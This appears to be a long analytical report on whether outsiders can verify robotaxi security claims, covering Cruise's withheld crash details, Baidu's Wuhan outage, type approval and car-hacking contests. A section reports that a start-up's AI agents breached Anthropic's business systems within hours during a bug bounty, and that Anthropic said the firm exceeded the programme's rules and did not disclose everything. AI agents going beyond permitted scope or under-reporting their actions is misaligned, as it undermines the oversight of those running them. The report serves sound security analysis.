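The closest real cases are crashes and outages. In two of them the company stopped service, so the drop in ridership doesn't show whether passengers still wanted to ride. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and regulators accused the company of withholding part of what had happened. It never reopened that service to the public. Baidu suspended service in Wuhan for about four months after the mass halt.

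Waymo drove more than a third of its driverless miles through June 2026 in the half-year after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, so its customers evidently did not leave en masse. But mileage includes empty trips and covers every city, and the fleet was growing. If more people want rides than there are cars, some customers can also leave without reducing the number of trips. Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would compare trips, waiting times and returning customers in San Francisco before and after the blackout.

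In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Two months later, Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported AAA's finding that 73% of drivers were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63%. By 2021, AAA's figure was 54%, according to Teslarati, so the fear had eased within three years if the questions were comparable.

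The figures in the same series were 55% for 2022, 68% for 2023 and 66% for 2024. AAA held its 2025 poll in January. If it polled equally early in the other years, the Cruise crash happened between the 2023 and 2024 polls and had no visible effect on the results. The large rise came before the crash, so the latest headline does not always explain a change in a poll.

None of these incidents involved an attacker. People may forgive a company more easily for a power cut than for leaving its systems open to attack, or they may blame the attacker and sympathise with the company. The incidents do show that regulators and the companies themselves can end a service faster than passengers can.

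### Repairing trust

Most research on repairing trust comes from other settings. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, civilians worked with a drone that gave them wrong advice. Their average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73, then rose to 3.29, recovering about a third of the loss. People whose drone apologised trusted it more on average (3.71) than people whose drone did not (3.26). These averages include ratings from before the mistake, so they don't show how much trust the apology restored.

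*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025), on online health advice, argues that repairing trust is harder than building it. People usually start out assuming a service is trustworthy. After a failure, trust can fall below where it started, and the provider also has to deal with anger and fear of further harm. By this reasoning, the two free rides that Baidu offered a stranded passenger in Wuhan would make up for the lost time but not the fear.

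Explanations may help people accept a self-driving car. *Information vs situation* (2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which a full picture of the car's surroundings made the ride less stressful, although it took more mental effort. Users who had seen the more informative display were also more willing to try a real self-driving vehicle. An explanation is less likely to convince people after a hack, because the attacker may control the display. If a ransom demand has just appeared on the screen, a phone call from the operator would be more convincing than another message there.

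Morgan recommends preparing passengers beforehand, as airlines do with safety briefings. *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal* gives this idea little support, though it is only a small piece of evidence. Older people rated their trust in a self-driving vehicle at 9.16 out of 10 after an unexpected stop and 9.00 after an expected one, which was not a significant difference. Both ratings were higher than the 7.11 they gave before the journeys. A harmless stop may not need a warning, and ratings this high leave little room for improvement.

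A briefing could be worthwhile even if it doesn't increase trust, because passengers would know about the emergency button before the car stops. In Wuhan, at least one passenger reached staff much faster with the button than others did by phone.

Visible fixes have the least direct evidence. In Pew's 2021 survey, 71% said regular reports on accidents would make driverless cars more acceptable. In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, three in four people wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and past riders wanted this as much as everyone else. A company could install a stop button that every passenger can see, though it would have to prevent people from halting the car in a fast lane. It has no comparable way to show passengers that it has replaced a stolen signing key or fixed a security flaw in its servers, so they have to take its word for those repairs.

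## Why can outsiders not check a company's claim that its system is secure?

Passengers can feel whether a robotaxi brakes smoothly, and anyone can compare published crash figures. A claim that the car is secure against hackers is much harder to check. The argument that outsiders cannot check it at all has four premises:

1. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure.
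2. A clean record limits how often random failures can be occurring, but not what an attacker may do next.
3. Buyers who cannot tell good security from bad will not pay extra for it, so vendors spend too little on it.
4. Companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons to keep it to themselves, some of them good.

All four are open to objections, which show how much a company could let outsiders check without helping attackers.

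### A claim that only an attack can settle

Here, a system counts as secure if it will keep out attackers in the future. A break-in shows that the system was not secure, but going without one, for however long, does not show that it is secure, because a break-in may still happen. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives a personal example of a six-character, lower-case password that had protected an account at a large online retailer for fifteen years, but that record does not make it a good password.

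A company therefore can never prove that its system is secure by pointing to what has happened so far, although its claim can be shown to be false. Critics can make claims that are unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could refute them. Kaspersky's prediction that attacks on vehicles' computers will become commonplace, for example, has no date, so no number of years with few attacks could refute it.

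Herley's main result is that security advice is unfalsifiable when it says that any measure is necessary. Suppose an expert says that every system that will stay safe has measure *X*. To refute this, someone would have to find a system that lacks *X* and will stay safe. But nobody can observe that a system will stay safe, because that depends on the future. The claim that *X* is sufficient, however, is refuted as soon as someone breaks into a system that has *X*.

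As a result, lists of security requirements tend to grow, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. For example, users who followed the advice to have a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi, even if each password were only moderately strong. A regulator with a long list of measures for robotaxis would struggle to tell which ones matter. A company that met the whole list could truthfully call itself compliant without being secure.

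The best reply is that companies can make narrower claims. Herley accepts that a claim can be tested once it states the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. The attacks on Instagram accounts through Meta's AI assistant provided such conditions, and the attackers took over only accounts without a second login step. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (2010) similarly requires that people be able to judge a claim about software true or false and support it with objective evidence. It allows negative claims, such as that the code contains none of the specific weaknesses on a list.

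Here is how a robotaxi company could replace vague claims with testable ones (the details are illustrations):

| Vague claim | Testable claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The car is secure | An intruder who controls the entertainment computer cannot send messages to the brakes | One forged message that arrives |
| Nobody can hijack a car remotely | A person with a stolen remote-assistance login cannot move a car faster than 2 miles per hour | One car that goes faster |
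| Updates are safe | The car rejects any software without a valid signature, and any version with a known flaw | One car that installs either |
| The company responds quickly | Repairs reach 95% of cars within 30 days of a report | Dated records of reports and repairs |

A system that passes such a test may still be vulnerable to an attacker whom the claim leaves out. Tesla's gateway would have passed a simple version of the third test, but not one that included Berard and Dehors' trick of swapping the file after the check.

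A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested, but it depends on its assumptions. *The HACMS program* (2017), about a US research programme that used proofs to eliminate exploitable bugs, describes a test of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert, which came with a proof that it worked correctly. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. Testing that used about six years of processor time found no bugs in CompCert's middle part, where all the other compilers had them.

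The same thing has happened with encryption. In the late 1990s, the US standards institute NIST held a contest to choose a new encryption standard, and the designers of one candidate, DFC, offered "provable" security. According to *Status Report on the First Round* (1999), the proof covered some kinds of attack within one mathematical model, and other cryptographers then attacked simplified versions of DFC using methods the model did not cover. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability."

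Even researchers often claim that a system is secure without saying which attacker it is secure against. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* (2026) examined 24 security claims from twelve studies of encryption keys derived from biological data. No claim was fully supported, and 14 had no support at all, often because the study did not describe an attacker. Many studies used statistical tests to show that their output looked random, but an attacker may still be able to reproduce random-looking output. These were academic papers with published methods, and a company's press statement usually contains much less detail.

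Outsiders would need fewer tests if they could infer a system's security from its design, as an engineer can calculate a bridge's maximum load from its drawings. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) quotes a proposal by the computer scientist Schneider for general laws that predict the consequences of design choices. Researchers have not yet agreed on a set of such laws. Herley and van Oorschot found little agreement even on what "scientific" means in security research (*Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, 2017).

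### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with no publicly confirmed takeover by a hacker. Statisticians use a simple method called the rule of three to work out what a record without events implies.

Suppose takeovers happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is then

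P(no takeover) = e^(−λ*N*)

A high λ would make such a clean record unlikely. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λ*N*) = 0.05, so λ*N* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/*N*

For 271.3 million miles, this gives at most about 1.1 takeovers per 100 million miles.

That limit is not very reassuring even if the assumptions hold. Waymo's cars now drive about 208 million miles a year, so the record is compatible with up to 2.3 takeovers a year. For an attack on the whole fleet, years are a better unit than miles, because a single attack would affect every car at once and doubling the number of cars would not double the evidence. Six years without such an attack are still compatible with a 40% chance of one each year.

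The rule works much better for mechanical faults. If a steering part had not failed in 271.3 million miles, its failure rate would probably be below 1.1 per 100 million miles, and the next 100 million miles should go about as well as the last, because nobody chooses when the part fails.

Someone who has found a way into the fleet could do nothing for 271 million miles and then stop every car on one evening. In that case there was never a constant rate of attacks to estimate. Until the attack, the record is the same whether nobody has a way in or somebody is waiting to use one.

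The record is still worth something if attackers tend to be impatient. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that somebody has a way in, and let *q* be the chance that such a person would already have used it in a way others would notice. After a clean record, the 20% becomes

0.2(1 − *q*) / [0.2(1 − *q*) + 0.8]

If every attacker waits, *q* is 0 and the probability stays at 20%. It falls to 11% if half of them would have struck by now, and to about 2% if nine in ten would have.

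Thieves and extortionists have a reason to exploit a flaw quickly, because the company may fix it any day, while a government preparing for a possible war has a reason to wait. A record of no known attacks is therefore fair evidence against profitable crime but very weak evidence against sabotage. It is also weak evidence against spying, which people may not notice.

The cars' software also changes as the miles add up, and any update can introduce a new flaw. A fleet of 3,000 cars is a more attractive target than the few dozen an operator starts with, so the early years may have seen few attacks mainly because there were few cars to attack.

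### A market where buyers cannot see what they pay for

A company could have weak security because good security is not profitable. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. One of these incentives comes from a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 with the example of the used-car market.

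Americans call a bad car a lemon. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, but the buyer does not, so the buyer offers the price of an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, and so does the price, until mostly lemons are left.

The same can happen with security. Suppose a secure household robot is worth $1,000 more to buyers than an insecure one and costs $400 more to make. If half the makers build secure robots and buyers cannot tell which half, buyers will pay an extra $500 for any robot. A careful maker keeps $100 of that after costs, while a careless one keeps all $500, so makers start to skip the security work. Once only a fifth of robots are secure, buyers pay an extra $200, and a careful maker loses $200 on each robot. Eventually nobody makes secure robots, although each one would have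 left the buyer and maker together $600 better off.

Anderson and Moore find aspects of a lemons market in many kinds of software, and point out that people cannot manage risks better until they can measure them better. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes their distinction between hidden information and hidden action. A robot's buyer cannot see its quality on the day of sale, which is hidden information, or whether the maker keeps fixing flaws for the next five years, which is hidden action.

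Security is harder to judge than a used car. Economists sort what people buy by when they can judge its quality:

- Search goods: before paying, such as the price of a robotaxi ride or the colour of a car.
- Experience goods: after using them, such as how smooth the ride is.
- Credence goods: not even afterwards. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and repairs are a standard example, because a car owner often cannot tell whether the part that the garage replaced was really broken.

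Security is closer to a credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. After a thousand uneventful rides, a passenger does not know whether the company's defences worked or nobody attacked. Even a successful attack does not prove the company was careless, because a careful company can be unlucky. A used car, by contrast, is largely an experience good, whose quality buyers learn through use. A bad car breaks down within months, the buyer complains, and a dealer who sells many of them gets a bad reputation. Concern for reputation keeps many dealers honest, but it does less to keep vendors careful about security.

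Better-informed customers would solve only part of the problem, because other people bear some of the harm. *Information Security Economics* describes Hal Varian's example of people who would spend $20 to keep a virus from destroying their own hard disk, but not to protect a rich company from an attack launched through their computer. A robotaxi passenger might likewise pay for protection against a crash, but probably not to keep a halted fleet from blocking an ambulance.

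The lemons argument faces two good objections here. One is that it assumes sellers know how good their security is. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) contends that sellers are as ill-informed as buyers, which produces a "Market for Silver Bullets" instead. It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its own defences as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely.

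If that is right, making companies publish what they know would help less than the lemons argument suggests. But vendors do know some things useful to buyers, such as how many staff accounts can access a car, how long the last repair took and whether anyone outside the company has tried to break in. Subaru, for example, could have counted the staff accounts with access to its cars, even though it did not know that its employee website was open to attack.

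The other objection is that a robotaxi operator runs its cars itself instead of selling them. It has a strong reason to protect its fleet, because it would lose fares, and perhaps its licence, if hackers stopped the cars. The lemons argument therefore fits cheap household robots better than robotaxis. It still applies to robotaxis in part, because an operator cannot lose more than the company is worth, while a large attack could cause the public much greater losses.

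### Good and bad reasons for silence

When a company learns of a flaw, it should usually keep the details secret until it has fixed the flaw. Valasek and Miller gave Fiat Chrysler months to prepare a patch for the Jeep before they published, because publishing earlier would have exposed drivers who had no way to protect themselves. A company may also have to withhold information to protect its customers' personal data, or to avoid warning a suspect while the police investigate.

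A company may also stay silent to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits or a fall in its share price. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive it has, because it says nothing in either case.

The best-known argument against relying on secrecy comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. He held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing a whole system takes much longer. The signature scheme in Tesla's gateway follows this principle, since anyone can look up how it works and only the signing key is secret. Unitree went against the intent of the principle by using the same key in all its robots.

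Openness also lets more people look for mistakes. The cryptographers could attack DFC because its designers had published it for the contest, and they found the weakness before anyone had adopted DFC as the standard.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers. A cipher is small enough for experts to study completely, and only its key has to be secret. A modern car runs far too much code for anyone to study completely, and that code almost certainly contains undiscovered flaws. Publishing all the code might help attackers find those flaws before the company does.

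The strength of this reply depends on what the company wants to hide. Anyone can buy a car and take it apart, so secrecy about its software only delays an attacker. An operator's servers are not for sale, so keeping their arrangement secret makes more sense, provided that the servers would also withstand an attacker who knew it.

The public mostly needs facts other than design details, such as how many break-ins happened last year, how long each repair took and what caused an outage that the company has since fixed. The seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in, a figure that might interest a competitor but would hardly help a hacker. If details are dangerous to publish, a company can show them in confidence to a regulator or an auditor, though the public then has to trust the regulator or auditor instead.

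### Cruise: a crash report that left out the dragging

The clearest proven case of a robotaxi company withholding safety information involved a crash rather than a hack. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

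Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published its report in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, but none of them mentioned it at those meetings. Staff had tried to play the full video instead of describing the dragging, and the firm thought a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive regulators.

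The authorities were less forgiving:

| Authority | Finding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles, October 2023 | The cars were unsafe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | Cruise had not promptly given it full information about the crash | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, September 2024 | Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
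| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion, so losing its permits was a much more serious penalty.

On the night of the crash, outsiders could verify that a woman was trapped under a Cruise car, but Cruise held the video and data showing that the car had dragged her after first stopping. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it had the full video by 13 October, eleven days after the crash. A regulator with the power to demand recordings could therefore settle the matter quickly, but only once it had a reason to request them.

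A hack could be much easier to hide than a crash, which leaves a victim, witnesses and an ambulance record. If an intruder copies location data, or tries and fails to tamper with an update, the only traces may be in the company's own logs, in which case no outside agency will have a record that could reveal it.

### Baidu: an outage without a published cause

About 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and the police preliminarily blamed a system fault. On 2 April, an official at the city's transport bureau said that the authorities were investigating the cause and would publish the result, according to FintecDaily. By 5 September, people in parts of Wuhan could order Baidu's cars again, but the company had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

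An official investigation or an unrepaired weakness is a fair reason for Baidu to delay describing the fault, but both reasons are weaker once the cars carry passengers again. If the repair is good enough for passengers to rely on, Baidu should be able to at least outline the fault.

Baidu published favourable figures in its third-quarter results, including 390 million kilometres of automated driving and about 170% more fully driverless orders in Shenzhen than in the previous quarter. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) notes that the robotaxi section did not mention Wuhan. Around the same time, local officials told a resident that the cars were doing road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial trials. Baidu also left out the size of the Shenzhen fleet, so readers could not tell how much of the growth came from adding cars.

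Outsiders can use videos, police statements and passengers' accounts to verify that many cars stopped, where some of them stood and how long some people waited, but not why the cars stopped. A faulty update, a crashed server, a broken connection and an attack on any of these could all look the same from the street. Passengers could still make phone calls, so the city's mobile networks had not failed completely, but the cars may have used a different network. There is no evidence that hackers were responsible, but outsiders cannot rule it out from public information.

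On 18 August, Baidu updated the risk notice in its ride-ordering app to list hacker attacks, along with network and power failures, as known risks that customers accept by ordering a ride. The notice also says that the technology is still in testing and that the company cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The notice is candid, but it doesn't explain how likely an attack is or what Baidu does to prevent one.

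### Cathedral and Anthropic: two accounts of one intrusion

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. They went in through other companies' software and needed less than 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The *Washington Post* broke the story after seeing a draft of Cathedral's report. The most detailed summary is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), and the two sides' accounts compare as follows:

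| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Less than 12 hours to find a way in | Several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
| What the agents reached | Meeting records, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models | A limited part of the sales, staff and IT systems, with some business contacts and account records, but no customer conversations, code or model weights |
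| Conduct | Kept its access to data to a minimum | Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything it had done |
| Importance | A warning to every American company | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

Some of these statements are compatible. Cathedral may have counted only the hours its agents ran before they got in, while Anthropic included the earlier failures. Salaries and job offers could well be in "a limited part" of the staff systems. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) shows that much of the dispute was about what the intrusion meant for national security, which is partly a matter of judgement.

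Both companies also had something to gain. Anthropic has customers to reassure, and Cathedral sells AI security tools, so a dramatic break-in is good advertising for it. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it.

An outsider can be fairly confident of the points on which both sides agree: Cathedral's agents got in, used flaws in other companies' software, and saw internal business data. The *Post* also got one outside opinion by showing Cathedral's draft to Alex Stamos, the security chief of Cognition, another AI company. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he called the risk of connecting such software a huge problem for everyone.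 But he was judging Cathedral's draft, which gives only one side's account.

Settling the remaining disputes would take both companies' logs, which would show whether Cathedral had disclosed everything it did and whether its agents could have gone further. Outsiders also cannot check whether they use the same vulnerable software, because Cathedral withheld the suppliers' names for security reasons. That was sensible while the flaws were open, but Anthropic has since said it switched the software back on after the suppliers confirmed their repairs.

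Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. How reassuring that is depends on how much its monitoring would have caught. Anthropic said the monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us", which suggests it had missed the rest. A stealthier intruder might have left no evidence for Anthropic to find.

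## Which outside checks give a security claim weight?

No outside check can prove that a system will keep attackers out, but some checks make a company's claim more believable. How much more depends mainly on how often an insecure system would pass the same check:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | secure) / P(pass | insecure)

"Secure" has to mean something specific here, for instance that an intruder in a car's entertainment computer cannot reach the brakes. Suppose an observer starts at even odds and every secure car passes. If 80% of insecure cars pass too, a pass raises the observer's confidence from 50% to only 56%. If 20% of them pass, confidence rises to 83%. Nobody appears to have measured these percentages for real checks, but one can often see how an insecure system could get through:

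| Check | Who does it | What it examines | How an insecure system could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval | A government authority, or a testing firm it appoints | The carmaker's security process, its documents and a sample of its defences | The carmaker overlooked the flaw, or put it there |
| US self-certification | The carmaker | Federal safety standards, which do not cover hacking | Nobody has to look for the flaw |
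| California's permit | The state's motor vehicle department | Test miles, a safety case and the company's own certifications | The company's assurance is wrong |
| Bug bounty or contest | Independent researchers | Whatever the company or organiser opens to attack | The flaw is in a system that is off limits |
| Reporting duty | The company, which reports to an authority | Crashes, or attacks the company has noticed | The attack caused no crash, or nobody noticed it |
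| Audit of an AI developer | An outside auditor | The developer's safety practices | The auditor checks the wrong things |
| Exclusion by origin | A government | Who owns or controls the supplier | The supplier is from a friendly country but careless |

### Type approval

Of the official checks, type approval looks most closely at a car's security. The rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, though countries elsewhere also apply its vehicle regulations. In the EU, new vehicle types have needed this approval since July 2022 and existing types since July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the British approval authority. The procedure has six steps:

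1. The carmaker sets up a cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities by which it finds and treats the risk of attack. The system has to cover a model from development until the last car is off the road.
2. An approval authority assesses this system and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that is valid for up to three years.
3. For each model, the carmaker carries out a risk assessment, builds defences and tests them. It has to consider a long list of threats, including staff who abuse their access to the company's servers.
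4. The authority, or a testing firm it appoints, reads the documents and tests a sample of the defences on a real vehicle. It can do this alone or together with the carmaker.
5. The authority grants or refuses approval. It must refuse if, for example, the carmaker left a known risk untreated or supplied too little information.
6. At least once a year, the carmaker reports new attacks and confirms that its defences still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, which may cost the model its approval.

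UN Regulation 156 requires a similar procedure for the carmaker's software update system. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls both regulations "audit based" and says they need a very different approach from conventional vehicle rules. Its staff assess the management system and interview the people involved.

Carmakers can follow ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard that closely matches Regulation 155, for the risk assessment. Engineers list what an attacker could damage and how, then rate each attack by its impact and feasibility. The two ratings together give a risk value, and the company decides whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. Engineers can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. The four-month attack on Tesla's gateway would count as fairly difficult by this measure. Such a rating can go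 out of date quickly if AI starts to supply the expertise, so the regulation's requirement that carmakers keep their assessments current is very important.

A pass carries some weight because it shows that the company has people responsible for security, has considered the known threats and has a procedure for dealing with new ones. A carmaker that stopped answering researchers, as the robot maker Unitree did, should have trouble keeping its certificate.

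The tests on the vehicle are weaker evidence, because they cover only a sample. Suppose a carmaker has documented 200 defences, of which five do not work, and the authority picks 20 at random. The chance that it misses all five is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 0.59

The regulation sets no sample size. It directs authorities to concentrate on the risks that the carmaker's assessment rated as high, which is sensible but means the carmaker's judgement influences what they test. If its engineers wrongly rated a risk as low, the authority is less likely to test the defence against it.

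Type approval also examines only one of the companies behind a robotaxi. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain it, so a developer of driving software or an operator takes part through the manufacturer, which must manage the risks from its suppliers. The public learns little from the result, because the authority keeps trade secrets confidential and the visible outcome is a circled letter E on the vehicle.

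Regulators are still working on other gaps. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal to make one authority issue both the management certificate and the approval of the model, so that it can consider them together. Another document on the site covers the question of what legal basis the duties have once production of a model has ended. This matters for security because a car may stay on the road for 15 years after that.

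The EU's NIS Cooperation Group says type approval addresses 10 of the 14 top risks in its assessment, if carmakers and authorities apply the rules properly. One of the other four concerns chargers, which come under different rules. The remaining three are the ones that involve a hostile state, and the group concludes that type approval, which was built mainly for traffic safety, does not sufficiently protect against coerced suppliers. Osborne Clarke's *Cybersecurity in the connected and autonomous vehicle supply chain* (2026) also identifies supply-chain attacks as the main gap.

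The reason is that most of the evidence in this procedure comes from the carmaker, which describes the threats, documents the defences and tests them first. This can work well when the carmaker and the authority both want to keep attackers out. But if a government has ordered the carmaker to build in a way to stop its cars, the carmaker will leave it out of the documents, and testing a sample of the documented defences will not reveal it.

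### Self-certification in the United States

US carmakers certify for themselves that a model meets federal safety standards. They do not need an authority's approval before selling it, but NHTSA, the road safety regulator, can investigate afterwards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a recent case. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and notified NHTSA that it had certified them. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the process and data behind the certification, including whether Tesla had decided that some standards did not apply.

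Even a thorough inquiry of this kind would show little about hacking, because the federal standards do not cover it. For the same reason, self-certification is not evidence that a car is secure against hacking, though the car may be very secure. NHTSA published cybersecurity guidance for carmakers in 2022, but it is voluntary.

NHTSA can order a recall only after someone has found a flaw, and in the Jeep case two outside researchers found it. Supporters of the American system can still point out that it gets new designs onto the road faster while leaving NHTSA able to act against dangerous flaws.

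Planned federal rules deal mostly with driving. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda includes a plan to seek public comment on how to assess the vehicles' safety. Cannon's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that reached a House subcommittee in February 2026, would also address cybersecurity.

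Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, a company may not deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads until the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has approved its application. The DMV announced the current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Fredly (2026) gives the main conditions in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. A company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one. It must also submit a "structured safety case", an organised argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

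The test miles can reveal driving mistakes, but a clean record is almost no evidence that a car can resist attackers. California has relied on companies' own assurances about hacking. Inside Cybersecurity's *California DMV to require cyber certification for autonomous cars* (2024) describes a draft requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles could detect and respond to attacks in line with industry best practice. The advantage of tying this self-certification to a permit is that the state can take the permit away, as it did from Cruise, so a company that gives a false assurance risks its whole business in California.

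Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that one of the new conditions requires a company, within two minutes of an emergency message, to direct its fleet to leave an area and stay away. This should keep robotaxis away from fires, but the messages need protection because anyone who could forge one could clear a district of robotaxis.

### Attacks by invitation

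An insecure system is more likely to fail testing by independent attackers than any other outside check. In a bug bounty programme, a company lists the systems that outsiders may attack and sets the rules. Contests work the same way, but in public and over a few days.

The largest public car-hacking contest is Pwn2Own Automotive, held in Tokyo each January. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that researchers used 76 previously unknown flaws and won $1,047,000 in three days. Nearly half the flaws and the money came on the first day, when Childs counted 30 entries, not all of them successful. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results* (Zero Day Initiative, 2025) reports that researchers won $886,250 for 49 flaws the year before. The 2026 contest had more categories, so the increase does not show that cars have become less secure.

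Most of the successful attacks were on chargers and entertainment units, including Tesla's. SecurityWeek reports that one team won the largest single prize awarded, $60,000, for breaking into an Alpitronic fast charger through its charging plug. No one claimed the top reward, $500,000, which SecurityWeek had announced for a remote takeover of Tesla's Autopilot.

The unclaimed prize is some evidence that Autopilot is hard to hack. But a team that gives itself a one-in-five chance of winning $500,000 can expect only $100,000 on average. If the attack needs a year's work by several specialists, they would do better to attack a charger instead. A government that wanted to disrupt another country's traffic could afford to spend much more. The prize therefore suggests only a rough minimum for what the attack would cost these researchers.

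The overlap between teams is a less obvious source of evidence. On the last day of the 2026 contest, seven of the 13 entries relied at least partly on a flaw that another team had already used or that was already known. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If one team finds *a* flaws in a product, a second independently finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the total number is roughly

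*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*

If two teams each find ten flaws and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 20, of which five are still unknown. If only one flaw is on both lists, the estimate is 100, with 81 unknown. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first. Even so, a company that published such figures for its product would tell buyers more than one that only announced how many flaws it had fixed.

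### Who chooses the target?

A company decides what outsiders may attack in its own programme, which weakens the evidence. If it opens its phone app but not its staff website, a year without serious reports is evidence only about the app. Contests have a similar problem. Trend Micro's *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems* names Tesla as the sponsor of the 2026 contest and Alpitronic as a partner, and both companies' products were targets.

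This arrangement still provides a real test. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Gears Up* lists eight Tesla targets, including the gateway and Autopilot, and researchers broke into products from both companies. Tesla deserves more credit than companies that offer nothing to attack. But none of the contest's six categories covered a carmaker's cloud servers, its staff websites or a robotaxi operator's backend.

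A series of Chinese contests suggests that these are the places to look. Wang, Ning and colleagues organised eight contests between January 2023 and April 2024, which they describe in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026). Each contest lasted about 15 days, and together they involved 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers, including Tesla, BMW and Audi. Teams first studied a car without any technical documents, then had to repeat their attack on a second car of the same model to which they had no legitimate access.

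The contests uncovered 592 confirmed flaws, about 12 per vehicle, and researchers submitted another 57 outside the contests. Of the 649 flaws, 37.8% were in cloud platforms and 32.0% in entertainment systems. The most common was a failure to check whether a user had permission to do something, the same kind of mistake that exposed Kia's and Subaru's customers.

The manufacturers had authorised these tests, participants signed non-disclosure agreements, and the published results leave out which model had which flaws. So a buyer learns that connected cars in general have many flaws, but not which car to avoid. This secrecy is hard to justify once the manufacturers have repaired the flaws.

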